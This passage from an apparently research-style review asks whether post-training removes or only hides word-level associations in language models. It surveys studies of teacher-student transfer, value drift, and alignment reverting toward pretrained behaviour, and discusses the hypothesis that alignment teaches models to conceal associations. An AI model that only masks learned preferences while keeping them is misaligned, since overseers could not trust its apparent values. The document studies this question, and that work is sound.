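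An effect of prosody might be hard to remove for the same reason. If an assistant always judged an outcome to be bad when it followed the word "caused", reward training would have no other judgment to reinforce. Developers could supply sample answers that treat "caused" and "produced" alike, but they would first have to notice the problem.

### Transfer through unrelated tasks

Developers often train a small "student" model on answers written by a larger "teacher". Liu and colleagues tested whether this passes the teacher's preference on to the student when the questions have nothing to do with opinions. For each comparison and training path, they chose two Llama teachers that leaned in opposite directions. Each teacher answered 5,000 questions from each of three tasks: sentence puzzles, general-knowledge questions and school mathematics. They then trained three kinds of student on a teacher's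 answers to one task at a time.

Students ended up slightly closer to the group that their teacher favoured. Depending on the student model, the average gap between students of opposing teachers was 1.5 to 5.6 percentage points on questions covered in the teachers' training, and 1.0 to 3.8 points on new ones. The gap between the teachers was 62.8 points on the covered questions and 29.2 points on the new ones.

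The teachers' habits of favouring particular option numbers could explain some of the transfer. On the sentence puzzles, they chose option 1 between 13 and 95 per cent of the time, although it was correct for 51 per cent of the questions. But preferences also passed to students through general-knowledge questions with lettered options and through mathematics problems with written solutions. The effect was small but appeared in the averages for every task, comparison, training path and student model. If prosody transferred in the same way, a student could acquire it without seeing the text in which the teacher learned it.

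### Which stage changes a model's values?

In *Value Drifts*, Bhatia, Nayak and colleagues (2025) followed two Llama 3 and two Qwen3 models through post-training with ordinary datasets. They asked the models 550 questions on 11 topics, such as whether to stop immigration, and used GPT-4o to classify each answer as supporting, neutral or opposing.

Imitation changed the models' stances early, and the direction depended on the dataset. In WildChat, a dataset of real conversations with chatbots, 72.3 per cent of the relevant examples were neutral. Training on it raised the smaller Llama model's probability of giving a neutral answer about immigration by 38 percentage points, mostly within the first tenth of training. In Alpaca, a dataset of machine-written instructions and answers, 67 per cent of the relevant examples were supportive. Training on Alpaca made the same model 15 points more supportive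 of immigration but hardly more neutral. Both datasets exist mainly to teach models to follow instructions, so these changes were side effects.

Bhatia and colleagues found that later training on standard preference data usually changed the models' stances much less, although SimPO, a relative of DPO, raised support on climate change by 27 points. They attribute the generally small changes to the data, in which the preferred and rejected answers usually differed in style and length rather than stance.

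To test this explanation, they generated pairs of answers, one supporting a position and one opposing it. When the supportive answers were preferred, DPO raised support for immigration by 53 points and SimPO by 15. PPO, an older form of reward training that penalises a model for moving far from its starting point, changed nothing. When the opposing answers were preferred, DPO moved the model only part of the way toward opposition. A typical preference pair probably contains even less contrast in prosody than in stance, so preference training might leave prosody largely unchanged.

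A forum study from the MATS research programme, *Where Do LLM Values Come From?*, found larger changes during preference training. It followed Olmo-3-7B-Instruct through post-training with 43,960 questions, each setting two of 265 values against each other. Safety-related values, such as "trauma responsiveness", rose during imitation and fell during preference training. Reward training changed little, perhaps because it rewarded only answers a program could check.

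These results do not contradict those of Bhatia and colleagues, because the two responses in a preference pair can express the same view on immigration but differ in how readily they comply with a risky request.

The forum study then tried to predict the changes from the training data and the model as it was before training. Most predictions were better than chance, but the study describes its results as "somewhat inconclusive". One dataset meant to teach harmlessness made the model less safe. Its preferred answers were safer than the rejected ones, but less safe than what the model would have written anyway. To predict side effects on prosody, developers might also have to compare the training answers with the model's own, not just with each other.

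Refusals complicate the measurements. For some values, the answers that the test treated as most favourable were nearly always refusals, so a model could appear to hold those values by refusing often. Among 12 commercial models, value rankings correlated strongly with refusal in many cases, positively for Claude models and negatively for Gemini 2.5 Pro and Grok 4. In a new version of the test without refusals, the safety-related values still tended to rise and fall together. General caution could affect a test of prosody too. If post-training made a model wary of all unfamiliar drugs, it would judge the drug harshly after either verb, so only the difference between the verbs would be informative.

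### Returning to pretrained behaviour

Post-training usually involves far less text than pretraining. Ji, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Resist Alignment*, argue that this makes its effects easy to reverse, and compare the two bodies of data to a stiff spring and a weak one joined end to end. When something pulls on both, the weak spring stretches more. In their idealised model, a small amount of further training changes how well the model fits each dataset in inverse proportion to the dataset's size:

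$$|\mathcal D_{\text{pre}}|\,\Delta_{\text{pre}}\approx|\mathcal D_{\text{post}}|\,\Delta_{\text{post}}$$

If the pretraining data were 1,000 times as large, the fit to the post-training data would worsen about 1,000 times as much.

Researchers trained Gemma 2B and Llama 2 7B on between 1,000 and 10,000 positive film reviews, then on between 100 and 2,000 negative ones. Models trained on a larger number of positive reviews wrote more positively at first, but their positivity fell faster once the negative training began, before the decline slowed. A similar test with safe and unsafe answers showed the same pattern. The initial fall was also faster in larger models and in models with more pretraining.

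Training on negative reviews would make any model more negative, so the fall alone does not show a return to pretrained behaviour. The later slowing is better evidence, because Ji and colleagues expected a model to resist further change once it was close to its original state. Their models were small by current standards, and they did not test the effect across all of pretraining and post-training. If the theory holds for prosody, the words that repeatedly appear near a given word throughout the pretraining corpus could regain their influence on the model after a little further training on unrelated text.

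Pretraining can also influence the scores used in reward training, because developers often build the reward model, which assigns those scores, from a pretrained language model. *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* (2026) compared how reward models rank words related to values. Those based on Llama favoured words for agency (achievement and control), while those based on Gemma favoured words for communion (bonds with other people). The pretrained and instruction-tuned versions of Llama and Gemma differed in the same way. This evidence is unusually close to the level of single words, but the words refer openly to things people value, so their meanings could explain the rankings without prosody.

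### Removing an association or no longer voicing it

An assistant that stops expressing a preference may no longer have it, or may only have learned to answer differently. Research on word embeddings provides an early example of this difference. By 2018, researchers had methods to remove gender bias from embeddings. One method adjusted words such as "nurse" so that they were no closer to "she" than to "he", and the usual measure of bias then fell sharply.

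Gonen and Goldberg (2019), in *Lipstick on a Pig*, showed that much of the gender information remained after debiasing. They took the 1,000 words with the strongest original bias and used a program to sort them into two groups by similarity. After one debiasing method, the groups still matched the words' original gender associations with 92.5 per cent accuracy, down from 99.9 per cent. After another, accuracy fell from 100 to 85.6 per cent. "Nurse" had moved away from "she" but stayed near "receptionist" and "caregiver", because most words kept their distances from one another. "Cause" could likewise stay close to verbs such as "inflict".

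Some researchers suspect that post-training has a similar effect on assistants. *Levels of Analysis for Large Language Models* (2025) sets out the hypothesis that alignment teaches models to conceal associations, which word-pairing prompts may still reveal. Bai and colleagues found biased pairings in GPT-4, which is consistent with this hypothesis, but they did not test the model before post-training.

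*Aligned but Blind* (2025) makes that comparison for racial stereotypes, using Llama 3 70B with and without alignment training. In some prompts, the model had to associate "black" and "white" with words for things such as guilt or weapons, while in others it had to rate a stated association. According to the paper's subtitle, alignment increases implicit bias "by reducing awareness of race". This suggests an explanation other than concealment, which is that an aligned model may be less likely to recognize that a prompt concerns race, and so may not apply what it learned about avoiding racism. A model would have learned no such restraint for the word "cause".

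Liu and colleagues' experiments offer another way to look for a hidden preference. They trained Llama models on 40 more examples that gave the opposing party's answers to questions outside the test. Among models with three stages of training, those that had first leaned Republican and later Democratic switched 83 per cent of their Democratic answers to Republican ones, compared with 28 per cent for models that had leaned Democratic at both points. The earlier preference may have survived the training that reversed it, but the reversed models may instead have had weaker Democratic preferences before they saw the 40 examples.

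Researchers could run a cleaner version of this test with the invented verbs "dorved" and "pelled". They would pretrain one model on text where "dorved" precedes bad outcomes and "pelled" precedes good ones, and another on text where both verbs precede good and bad outcomes equally often. They would then post-train both models until the choice of verb no longer affected their judgments, and give both the same few dozen examples in which "dorved" precedes something bad. If the first model needed far fewer of these examples than the second before "dorved" made its judgments harsher, that would mean post-training had hidden the association without removing it.
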